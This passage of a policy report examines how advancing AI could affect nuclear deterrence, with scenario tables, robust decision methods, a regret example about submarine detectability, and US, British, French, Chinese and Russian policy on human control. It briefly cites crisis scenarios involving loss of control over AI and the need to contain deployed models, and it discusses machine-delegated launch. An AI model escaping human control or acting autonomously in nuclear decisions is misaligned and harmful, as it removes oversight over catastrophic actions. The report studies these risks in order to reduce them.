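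A submarine in service from 2035 to the 2070s would spend its whole career alongside AGI if the Metaculus forecast is right. If the researchers' estimate for full automation is the relevant one, the submarine would retire about forty years before full automation.

Part of the gap comes from definitions. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job, yet the same survey put the two events 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues attribute this partly to wording, but they also describe real disagreement among three kinds of forecaster. Some think more computing power will be enough to produce AGI by the early 2030s. Others expect AGI to require new methods and perhaps several more decades. A third group thinks companies and governments will adopt even very capable AI slowly.

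Experts have underestimated AI progress in mathematics, as they did in the existential-risk tournament. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers, on average, expected algorithms to be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years. Nine years later, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic used its Claude model to solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve any of these problems by 2040 at only 30 percent.

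Faster AI progress is not always more dangerous. Horowitz expects the greatest risk when AI is good enough for armed forces to want it but not yet reliable enough to trust. They might pass through that stage sooner if AI improved very quickly, and might not deploy it at all if it improved slowly. His argument applies to warning systems, where reliability is the main problem, but not to submarine detection or a race for a decisive lead, which become more dangerous as AI improves.

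### Five futures and their signposts

In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology brought together more than 60 officials, technical experts and others to discuss four hypothetical scenarios. Its handout, *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, bases them on two uncertainties: how far states put AI into nuclear command and how strong the international rules are. In both stable scenarios, governments restrain themselves only after AI errors have nearly caused a disaster. Real governments cannot count on an accident that is frightening enough to change policy but does no harm.

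The institute's two axes leave out the hunt for submarines and the race for a decisive lead. The following futures add them:

| Future | What happens | Effect on nuclear risk | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested and limited AI | States use AI in warning, test officers with planted errors and keep it out of targeting | Falls, if officers go on catching errors | Two rival nuclear states begin to exchange records of failures in their AI systems |
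| Uneven automation | Vulnerable states automate warning and delegate launch, while others hold back | Rises most in regional crises | Intelligence agencies confirm that a state lets officers launch on a machine's signal when they cannot reach its leaders |
| Hiders win | Decoys and deception improve as fast as sensors | Second strike survives, but false signals may confuse warning systems | A navy's own AI-equipped hunters keep losing its missile submarines in exercises |
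| Finders win | Sensors expose submarines and mobile launchers faster than states can respond | Rises, as states launch on warning or consider striking first | The same hunters follow a missile submarine for a whole patrol |
| Race for a decisive lead | Abrupt gains convince a weaker state that it will fall behind for good | Rises through sabotage and retaliation | AI does more than half of AI research, and a government threatens a rival's data centres |

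The five futures can overlap. The finders' success could push vulnerable states into automation, and a race for a decisive lead could help the finders. Planners should therefore not assign the futures probabilities that have to add up to 100 percent.

The signposts also differ in quality. A navy can run the submarine exercise itself, but a rival may have better sensors than the ones used in the test. Sarma and colleagues suggest that crossing the 50 percent threshold for AI research would be a reason to revise long timelines. Only the AI companies can measure this well, and they have reasons not to publish the result. AI could also cross the threshold while its military effects arrive slowly, so the table pairs the threshold with a threat from a government.

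### The cryptography results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes that should resist quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found a new quantum method for attacking some of the mathematics behind two American encryption standards. The method has no practical use at present. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe. At the key sizes in use, it is far slower than attacks already known.

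The results matter for nuclear strategy because commanders need codes to keep messages secret and prove that orders are genuine. An enemy who could read the messages might learn where submarines patrol, and one who could forge them might send false orders or make crews doubt real ones. Enemies can also store encrypted messages now and decrypt them decades later. Governments do not publish how they protect launch orders, so outsiders cannot tell how far nuclear command depends on the two standards.

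Pruet and colleagues had come closest to foreseeing the results. In February 2026 they listed threats to "post-quantum" encryption, the kind Anthropic studied, among advances that could upset deterrence, and said AI's growing skill in mathematics was a particular concern. But they gave no date or probability, and placed the threat among areas where some progress seemed likely over the next few decades, whereas the first theoretical result came within ten months.

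The Institute for Security and Technology treated cryptography as fixed in its scenarios. The scenarios mention cyberattacks and false signals, but none includes an AI that finds new weaknesses in encryption. In the most cooperative one, states rely on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, to show that they are keeping their promises about AI.

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that in July another Claude model had already improved the known attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Planners who had chosen AI discoveries in cryptography as a signpost would have had four months' notice.

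The day before the announcement, an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the website of a new group of cryptographers, and people began to speculate that AI had broken the codes that protect banks. None of the published scenarios discussed here anticipated this panic. The rumour was false, and the papers corrected it about a day later. A government that heard in a crisis that its rival had secretly broken its codes might take much longer to learn the truth. It could not test a quantum attack, because the necessary machines do not exist.

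The cryptographers who reviewed the results expect the attack to improve, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. They do not know whether it will ever threaten the standards in use. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US agencies still have to move their most important systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030, and to post-quantum signatures a year later. The reviewers support the move and also advise organisations to build systems in which they can quickly replace any one algorithm, a hedge that works even if nobody foresees which algorithm will fail.

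## Choosing policies that hold up across many futures

An encryption system whose algorithms engineers can replace quickly is useful whether or not anyone breaks the current codes. Analysts of deep uncertainty look for similarly robust policies in other fields. They start with a decision and search for the futures in which it would fail, so they can compare policies before anyone agrees on how likely each future is.

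The approach grew partly out of an argument at RAND about computer models of war. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the British fleet took weeks to reach the South Atlantic. Analysts already knew which forces would fight, so RAND staff who distrusted the institution's combat simulations challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying the simulations offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what insight was worth if nobody could trust the predictions. RAND researchers later answered that a model that cannot predict a battle can still help a commander choose his forces, provided he runs it under many different assumptions and sees which choices do well under most of them.

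### Robust decision making

The best-known method of this kind is robust decision making. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast it with the usual analysis, in which a model describes a single best-estimate future. The method has five steps:

1. The people responsible for the decision list their options, the uncertainties they cannot control and the measures by which they will judge the results. Analysts then build or borrow a model that connects the three.
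2. The analysts generate hundreds or thousands of futures, each a different combination of values for the uncertainties, and run every option through every future. Nobody has to say how likely each future is.
3. For each future, they find the option with the smallest loss and subtract that loss from the loss of every other option. The difference is an option's regret in that future. An option can have a large loss and no regret, if all the alternatives would have been worse.
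4. Software searches the results for a short description of the futures in which an option does badly, such as "sensors improve quickly and arms control collapses".
5. The planners change the option to remove the weakness, often by adding a signpost and a planned response to it, and then test it again.

In the fourth step, planners find out which driving forces matter by seeing which ones make the plan fail. They build scenarios from those forces instead of choosing two in advance, as users of the two-by-two matrix do.

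An early study of climate policy by David Robalino and Robert Lempert illustrates these steps. They compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together, and neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they kept 1,611 futures in which it reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000. Projected emissions in the middle of this century still differed up to tenfold across these futures. The tax alone was best if climate damage was small and new technology spread easily. The combination was best in most other futures, and where it came second its regret was small. A computer search for futures that would overturn this conclusion found none.

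According to RAND's *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, the method's main output is a set of trade-off curves that compare the options on the measures the Air Force cares about, but officials still make the choice. RAND also asks whether the Air Force has enough staff for this kind of planning.

### Two RAND studies of munitions

In *Weapon Mix and Exploratory Analysis*, Brooks, Bankes and Bennett (1997) studied how many weapons of each type the US should stock for attacks deep in enemy territory. They used a model to find the stock that would finish a hypothetical 2001 campaign in Southwest Asia in the fewest days. With the best estimates for every input, the campaign took 22 days and used far more of Weapon 1 than of the other two weapons.

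Relying so heavily on Weapon 1 seemed risky, because an enemy might jam it, so the researchers ran the model again with lower reliability:

| Reliability of Weapon 1 | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 | Weapon 3 | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15,502 | 6,960 | 5,003 | 22 |
| 90% | 12,781 | 9,570 | 5,794 | 22 |
| 85% | 12,927 | 9,617 | 5,206 | 22 |
| 80% | 12,446 | 10,291 | 6,101 | 23 |

As reliability fell, the recommended number of Weapon 1 dropped, rose and dropped again. Brooks and colleagues tested each of the last three mixes at all three reliability levels. All three finished in about 22 days at 90 and 85 percent reliability, and in 23 days at 80 percent. The recommendations had changed because the model picked the fastest mix, even when it was faster by only a fraction of a day. Without this test, an official might have concluded that the model was faulty, that the data had to be more precise,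 or that the Air Force should buy enough of everything to be safe.

A search for weapon mixes with similar results found 196 that finished in 22 to 23 days at full reliability, some using only 5,000 of Weapon 1. Some mixes also met the target when Weapon 1's reliability was 90 or 85 percent, so a planner who bought one of them would not need to know the exact figure. A commander worried about jamming could choose a mix with little of Weapon 1, and a budget official could choose a cheap one. The search took 1,150 runs of the model, which required four or five days of computing and ten weeks of an analyst's time.

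These mixes are robust only to the factors the researchers varied. The model assumed good weather and no aircraft losses, and it left out the hunt for mobile missile launchers, which would be one of the hardest tasks in any attack on nuclear forces. The researchers also suggested choosing a mix that would work in a second theatre, but they illustrated this with hypothetical results for that theatre.

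Cost matters as well as days. Loeb (2005), in a dissertation at RAND's graduate school, criticised the Pentagon for predicting its need for precision weapons from a few specific scenarios and for not treating cost as an integral factor. *Beyond Precision* (2023), a briefing by the US defence think tank CSBA, lists a cost of about $34,000 for a common guided bomb and $1.25 million for a long-range air-launched missile.

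In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) simulated many thousands of possible 20-year series of campaigns and tested different stocks of air-launched weapons in each. The strategy they identified as robust depended on the rules for restocking after each campaign as well as on the mix of weapons. Brooks and colleagues could not have found this because their model stopped when the campaign ended. Restocking is now a practical concern, since Pentagon officials cited in Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression?* say that the United States has used up about half of its stock of some offensive weapons, including Tomahawk cruise missiles. But the 2016 study was a proof of concept, so it is not evidence that the method has improved what the Pentagon buys.

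### Assumption-based planning

Planners without a model can still look for ways a plan might fail. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* describes a five-step method that he and others developed at RAND for the US military. It starts with an existing plan. A defence ministry that intends to rely on missile submarines until the 2080s could use it as follows.

First, the planners list the plan's assumptions: the submarines will stay hidden at sea, orders will reach them, the missiles will work, and the shipyards will deliver on time.

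Second, they pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing (the plan fails if they are wrong) and vulnerable (some plausible event could make them wrong during the plan's lifetime). The assumption that the sea will hide the submarines is both. The assumption that the missiles will work is load-bearing but less vulnerable, because a navy can keep testing them.

Third, they choose signposts for those assumptions. Fourth, they look for shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, such as building quieter submarines. Fifth, they look for hedges, which prepare for an assumption failing. Dewar illustrates the difference with a driver who has to get to a restaurant in an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedge. For the ministry, a hedge might be a design for a mobile land-based missile, ready for production.

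Dewar thinks the method is most valuable for finding assumptions that planners did not know they were making. In 1987 his team noticed that a proposed US military doctrine took for granted that the country would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and the doctrine's writers revised it to address the point. The Institute for Security and Technology made the same kind of assumption in its scenarios by treating cryptography as fixed.

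The evidence that the method works comes mainly from such cases, and Dewar concedes that it is hard to count surprises that did not happen. One of his examples also shows that finding an assumption is not always enough. In late 2000 his team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed endless economic growth, but the market turned down before the company had fully considered the alternative.

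### An invented example: will submarines become trackable?

Suppose a government has planned a submarine-only nuclear force, but better sensors might one day expose the submarines. It could keep the plan, diversify now by also building mobile land-based missiles, or fund designs and test sites now but build the missiles only if signposts show that submarines are becoming easier to detect.

The numbers below are invented. Each is a loss that combines money and danger on a single scale, and the regret is in brackets:

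| Option | Sea stays opaque | Partly transparent | Fully transparent | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan | 0 (0) | 40 (15) | 100 (55) | 100 | 55 |
| Diversify now | 30 (30) | 35 (10) | 45 (0) | 45 | 30 |
| Fund options and wait | 10 (10) | 25 (0) | 60 (15) | 60 | 15 |

If the sea becomes fully transparent, the government's best choice is to diversify now, for a loss of 45. Waiting would bring a loss of 60, so the regret from waiting is 15.

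A government that wants to limit its worst possible loss would diversify, because it would then lose at most 45. One that wants to minimize its maximum regret would wait. The rules give different answers because only the regret rule counts the 30 that diversifying wastes if the sea stays opaque. Neither rule is correct in general. A government that expects to be judged on whether it avoided disaster may prefer the worst-case rule, while one that has to defend its spending against the alternatives may prefer the regret rule.

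Even rough probabilities can help. If the middle future is left out and p is the probability that the sea becomes fully transparent, the expected loss is 100p for keeping the plan, 10 + 50p for waiting and 30 + 15p for diversifying. Keeping the plan has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.20, waiting when p is between 0.20 and about 0.57, and diversifying when p is higher.

The government therefore does not need to know p exactly, only whether it is above 0.20. Two advisers who put it at 25 and 50 percent should make the same choice, while two who put it at 10 and 30 percent should choose differently, even though their estimates are fewer percentage points apart. The Carnegie Endowment's forecasters differed by many orders of magnitude on the chance that a crisis with China would lead to a nuclear attack on a US state, but none put it above about 9 percent. They would all have agreed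 on a decision that depended only on whether the chance was above 20 percent.

The possibility of partial transparency, the middle future, makes waiting look better. If partial transparency has a 40 percent chance, waiting beats keeping the plan however unlikely full transparency is, and it beats diversifying until the chance of full transparency reaches about 46 percent.

Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019) apply a related method, info-gap analysis, to defence spending. Its users decide what result they can accept, then choose the option that would still deliver it under the largest error in their estimates. Suppose the government's best guess is that the sea will stay opaque, and it can accept an expected loss of 35. In the two-future version of the example, keeping the plan meets that limit until p reaches 35 percent, diversifying until 33 percent and waiting until 50 percent, so waiting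 tolerates the most error. If the government can accept a loss of 40, diversifying tolerates the most, up to 67 percent. Ben-Gad and colleagues conclude that when the likelihood and outcome of war are extremely uncertain, governments usually do better to seek an acceptable result in this way than to maximise expected utility.

### Who chooses the futures

Critics can object that analysts who claim to do without probabilities bring them back when they choose which futures to test. The invented example is open to this objection. Suppose the planners add a fourth future, in which a rival secretly learns to track the submarines. The signposts then give no warning, so a government that waited has paid 10 for options it never used and still suffers the full loss of 100. Its regret is 110 minus 45, or 65. Diversifying now then has the smallest maximum regret, although the first three futures are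 unchanged. Deciding whether the fourth future is plausible enough to include requires a judgment about probability.

Counting the futures in which a policy does well raises the same problem. If nine of every ten futures are variations on one in which submarines stay hard to detect, keeping the plan will look robust.

The best reply is to make the hidden judgment explicit by asking how likely the government is to miss the signposts if the sea becomes fully transparent. As the chance of a miss grows, the average loss from waiting in that future rises from 60 towards 110, and once the chance exceeds 30 percent, diversifying is the better choice by the regret rule. Naval officers may be unable to say how likely a miss is, but they may be able to say whether the chance is above or below 30 percent. The chance of a miss also affects how far a rough estimate of p can settle the choice. At 30 percent,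 waiting has the lowest expected loss only when p is between 0.29 and 0.40, and if the chance of a miss is above about 43 percent, waiting is never the best of the three options.

Analysts can also ask people who disagree with the plan to add futures, or use a computer to search for futures that would reverse the conclusion, as Robalino and Lempert did. These precautions reduce bias but do not remove it, because a computer can search only the uncertainties that someone has included in the model.

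### Opponents who adapt

Military rivals study a government's plans and adapt to them, unlike the weather in the climate and water supply problems that robust decision making has often dealt with. Brooks and colleagues, however, calculated their 196 mixes for a fixed list of targets. According to CSBA, America's adversaries have responded to precision weapons by keeping US aircraft and ships at a distance and by dispersing and hiding their own forces, which greatly increases the number of weapons a campaign would need. A mix could pass every test in the model and still fail because the enemy had anticipated it.

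Analysts can treat the opponent's response as another uncertainty and test each option against a rival who ignores it, one who copies it and one who builds a countermeasure. Players in a wargame could suggest responses the analysts had not thought of. The worst-case rule makes more sense against an opponent than against the weather, because an opponent looks for the weakest point. In the submarine example, the rule favours diversifying, because a rival would then have to find mobile missiles on land as well as submarines at sea.

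Signposts are the part of the method most vulnerable to an opponent. A rival that could track submarines would have good reason to hide it, so the chance of missing the signpost depends partly on the rival's choices. A navy should therefore prefer signposts it controls, such as its own submarine-hunting exercises.

### Disagreement about how nuclear war starts

The method needs a good model, because running a bad one many times does not improve the results. This is the most serious difficulty for nuclear strategy, where there is no agreed model of escalation. Engineers can measure how often a bomb hits its target, but nobody can measure how often a limited nuclear strike leads to an all-out war. Most mathematical work on deterrence has dealt with large Cold War exchanges, not limited nuclear use in a regional conflict.

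When analysts cannot agree on which of three models is best, Brooks and colleagues propose looking for a choice that does well in all of them. This works only if the models differ in what they leave out. If all three leave out false alarms, that choice may still do badly when a false alarm occurs.

The same approach works for disagreements about values. Suppose a critic in the submarine example thinks mobile missiles would make any crisis more dangerous, and adds 20 to the loss wherever the government builds them. That raises all three losses for diversifying now, and the loss for waiting if the sea becomes fully transparent. The largest regrets become 35 for keeping the plan, 50 for diversifying and 15 for waiting, so the critic would also wait. An advocate of larger forces thinks the missiles would strengthen deterrence, and subtracts 20 in the same places. His largest regrets are 75 for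 keeping the plan, 10 for diversifying and 15 for waiting, so he would diversify now, but waiting is a close second.

The critic and the advocate still disagree about whether mobile missiles are dangerous, but they might agree to pay for the designs and test sites, which is the government's next decision. With other numbers, the two could have wanted opposite things. They could then at least tell from the calculation that they disagree about the danger of the missiles and not about the future of submarine detection.

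Analysts can also limit the model to what they understand. They could simulate how many submarines would survive an attack under different assumptions about sensors, and judge separately whether anyone would launch such an attack. The results would not show whether a stronger force might provoke the war it was meant to prevent, which is the main dispute between the schools of nuclear strategy.

### Rating capabilities without a model

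In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use expert ratings instead of a model. They study crises caused by advanced AI, which they think governments cannot usefully rank by likelihood. They give the example of pandemic influenza, which topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The resulting preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19.

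The researchers collected scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. For variety, they chose three yes-or-no features for each kind, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios with every combination. They then listed 65 capabilities a government might need, each an action applied to a target, such as containing a model that a company has already deployed.

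For each capability and scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the capability applies, whether a competent government could use it in time without preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate the capability's effectiveness and side effects on a three-point scale. A government can then apply a decision rule to the ratings. Under the "no-regret" rule, it counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without serious side effects. This is not the regret calculated in the submarine example.

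The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and the research team did the rating itself. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except one, which counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in about 4 percent of the scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing deployed models. General capabilities may rank high under the other rules partly because their descriptions are broad enough to fit almost any crisis. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if these high rankings hold up, a government could act before deciding how much risk to accept.

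All but one of the 13 capabilities would need preparation in advance, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once. If those ratings are right, a government that prepared only half of the capabilities might gain very little in such a crisis. Ranking each capability separately would not reveal this.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that choosing futures is a problem. Without weights, the result depends on which futures are included, but assigning weights brings back the predictions they wanted to avoid. They cite the scenarios that the US government used for national emergency planning. Terrorism featured in 12 of the 15, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards it.

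A nuclear ministry could rate crisis hotlines, replaceable encryption and spare communication links in the same way, without agreeing on how a nuclear war would start. It could use the ratings to decide what to have ready, but not how much to buy or when. In the submarine example, diversifying now and waiting differ only in when to buy, so the ministry would still need to estimate the consequences of delay.

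## What governments do to prepare

Governments seldom explain how they make decisions about nuclear forces. The fullest public account of American practice comes from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. One of their committees asked officials in many agencies how they judge the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, and how those judgments affect strategy.

### How American officials judge nuclear risk

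The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) concluded that most officials who deal with nuclear war rely on "intelligence-informed leadership judgment", in which senior people read the intelligence and decide, often considering only the worst case or the most likely one. This is quick, which matters in a crisis, but the committee considered it open to bias and groupthink. It thought that officials who looked at more scenarios would be more likely to notice rare, catastrophic possibilities in advance.

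The committee also found a gap in American intelligence. Agencies assess foreign threats but, partly because of the rules on intelligence oversight, do not usually analyse how those threats interact with American plans. Adversaries now rely on nuclear weapons to deter an American attack, so judging how deterrence might fail requires considering what the United States might do. For example, an assessment of whether China would use a nuclear weapon over Taiwan is of little use if it leaves out whether American aircraft would bomb the mainland.

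Two organisations do more systematic work. US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, assesses the risk that deterrence will fail, but it describes the risk in words rather than numbers and focuses on military objectives. The Department of Homeland Security has a model that generates millions of nuclear terrorism scenarios. In 2024 no part of the government could combine such work into an overall analysis of how nuclear weapons might be used. The committee suggested setting up a permanent group under the national security adviser, and said the group could begin by writing a shared set of scenarios.

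Several people who briefed the committee said that senior leaders rarely took part in nuclear exercises. The Cold War games that Pauly studied included players as senior as McGeorge Bundy.

### The Office of Net Assessment

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment used to do some of what the committee wanted. According to CNAS (2025), Henry Kissinger and James Schlesinger agreed in 1973 to create the office, which gave the defense secretary independent studies of the military competition with the Soviet Union. A net assessment compares the strengths, weaknesses and prospects of both sides, including those of the United States, which intelligence assessments leave out.

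Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in March 2025. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists* (2025) reports that he reassigned its staff and cancelled its contracts. The same day, Bertuca's *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (2025) reported that the Pentagon's spokesman said the department would rebuild the office around its own priorities.

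Sources conflict on what happened next. *Office of Net Assessment*, an online encyclopedia entry, describes the office as restored with a smaller budget, but the Department of Defense (2026) lists Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions" in its June record of key officials. Both could be right if the Pentagon revived the work without the director's post.

Yang (2025) argues in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* that closing the office pushes the Pentagon towards short-term priorities. The office had a mixed forecasting record, and O'Hanlon's audit only partly supported its belief that a military revolution was coming. The office's comparisons of opposing sides may be harder to replace than its predictions.

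Congress has meanwhile given a narrower task to a new Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. According to Lawfare, its senior defense officials must forecast the development of AI, assess rivals' progress and plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI). DefenseScoop (2025) adds that they must consider whether commanders will still be able to override AI. The law does not define AGI, so the officials will have to settle on a definition before anyone can check their forecasts.

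Britain's foreign ministry commissioned RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, which examined the systems that command conventional forces. The study concluded that current trends are potentially destabilising, because faster and more connected systems give attackers more targets and make miscalculation in a crisis more likely.

### Hedging in nuclear policy

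The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed hedging against an uncertain future as one of four roles for US nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 review dropped hedging from the list and put more emphasis on factories that could build weapons in response to new threats. Production capacity is easier to justify than weapons held in reserve, but it may take years to produce a warhead, while reserve weapons are available immediately.

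In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, called for limited nuclear options that "stand the chance of favorably managing escalation" (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). This is closer to a bet than a hedge, because such options are useful only if leaders can keep a nuclear war limited. In the CSIS war games on Taiwan, three of the seven wars in which China used nuclear weapons became general nuclear wars.

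In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced a larger French arsenal and a policy of "forward deterrence" to strengthen the security of other European states. This can be seen as a hedge, since it would matter most if American protection weakened.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had gone further in a joint 2022 paper, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice, where armed forces are most likely to use AI.

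Russia has made no matching pledge, although its published doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. Before their summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Russia, China and the United States were discussing an agreement on human control over nuclear AI, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*. The summit declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no date for it.

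The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a separate understanding between Trump and Xi, which he described in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This covers more operations than the 2024 statement but may demand less, because a person can be involved without being in control. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

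US law on AI in nuclear decisions is also unfinished. Congress's defence act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out the president's nuclear decisions, but it set no penalty. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's bill for 2027 would prohibit using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

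The House passed its bill in July, while the Senate had failed to open debate on its version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reports that negotiators are still working on a final text, so the prohibition is not yet law.

### Eight proposals

The proposals below address different parts of the problem. The table sets them against the five futures described earlier, in which states test and limit AI, vulnerable states automate, hiders win, finders win, or states race for a decisive lead:

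| Proposal | Helps most if | Helps little if | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of launch | Vulnerable states automate | Finders win | Retaliation is less certain if leaders die |
| More decision time | Vulnerable states automate | States race for a lead | Missiles in silos may be lost |
| Testing AI before it enters NC3 | States test and limit AI | Finders win | Delay, and skilled testers |
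| Training in bias | States test and limit AI | Finders win | Senior officials' time |
| Varied forces | Finders win | Vulnerable states automate | Many billions of dollars |
| Crisis communication | Hiders win and false signals spread | Finders win | Little money, much political effort |
| Published signposts | Finders win, or states race for a lead | Rivals can hide their progress | Rivals learn what to hide |
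| Scored forecasts | Trends show up in events within a few years | Change is abrupt | Officials' mistakes become visible |

### Human control and decision time

The best evidence for keeping people in the chain is the record of officers such as Petrov, who rejected a false alarm, but having people there is not enough. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the machine had failed to report, and as likely to follow a wrong instruction from it. A rule requiring two officers to approve a warning could therefore give less protection than it appears to.

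Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements have to turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. One such safeguard would require officers to confirm an attack with a sensor that does not feed the AI. Pravda.Ru lists another proposal, a one-way link between analytical software and launch systems, so that the software can inform people but not send commands.

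Some leaders may not want to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, because a threat is easier to believe when the leader has given up the power to back down. In their survey experiments, British MPs and members of the public found automated threats more credible in some circumstances. Survey answers are weak evidence about a real crisis, but these point to a motive for rejecting or breaking a pledge to keep human control.

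Others object that nobody can verify a pledge about software. A former US nuclear-command officer writes in Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026) that "arms control that cannot be verified is theater". Yet he would negotiate a ban on systems that authorise strategic attacks autonomously, which outsiders could not verify either. Officers who object to an automated system could still cite such a ban inside their own government.

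Extra minutes to decide would give people more chance to use their judgment. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the United States is modernising its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and that AI could improve how its warning systems process and verify information. But a president gains more time by being willing to wait for an attack to land. If starting a nuclear war by mistake is 100 times worse than losing the missiles in their silos, launching on warning makes sense only when the president is more than 99 percent sure that the attack is real.

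This calculation assumes that other forces would survive. If better sensors exposed the submarines too, a country that waited could lose its whole ability to retaliate. If a mistaken war were only ten times worse than that loss, the threshold would fall to about 91 percent. Waiting is therefore easiest to defend while submarines stay hidden. Advocates of silo-based missiles object that a promise to wait would encourage an enemy to attack the silos.

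### Testing AI and training the people who use it

The Federation of American Scientists wants armed forces to test AI before it enters nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A small test can reveal that officers miss many of a system's errors. Officers who catch 80 percent of errors would have about a 1 percent chance of catching all of 20 planted ones, whereas officers who catch 99 percent would have an 82 percent chance. Proving high reliability takes a much longer test, because officers would have to catch about 300 planted errors in a row before testers could say, with 95 percent confidence, that the officers miss fewer than one in a hundred.

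The hardest part is making the errors realistic, and testers have to include the officers as well as the software.

The Senate committee's bill would require such realism in tests of autonomous weapons and military AI, and would have the Pentagon's office of operational testing (DOT&E) check for it. The Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), a critic of the changes, quotes a government audit's finding that an earlier reorganisation had "reduced DOT&E's capacity" to oversee testing. Both chambers' bills would also create records of AI failures. The Senate version includes near misses, which could supply some of the planted errors.

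The European Leadership Network recommends training decision-makers to recognise bias. The experiment with two-person crews is partly encouraging. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow the machine's wrong instructions, but no better at noticing what it had missed. The volunteers were not warning officers. Training is inexpensive, but senior leaders need it most, and they rarely attend nuclear exercises.

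### Varied forces

A government that keeps several kinds of nuclear force has some protection if sensors expose one of them. Suppose submarines and mobile missiles each have a 10 percent chance of becoming easy to find. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both do is 1 percent. But one advance in AI could expose both, since the same software might analyse sonar and satellite images. If mobile missiles became easy to find in half the cases where submarines did, the chance would be 5 percent. To be well protected, a country therefore needs forces that survive for different reasons.

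Britain's own nuclear weapons are all on submarines. In 2025 the government decided to buy twelve F-35A aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs for NATO. The aircraft would add a second kind of nuclear force, but Britain could not use the bombs without American consent, so they could not replace the submarines if Washington refused.

Critics of the American sea-launched cruise missile object to its expense and argue that new nuclear weapons displace conventional ones and alarm adversaries. In the scenario where vulnerable states automate, more American or Chinese weapons could increase the fear that drives them to do so.

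### Crisis communication

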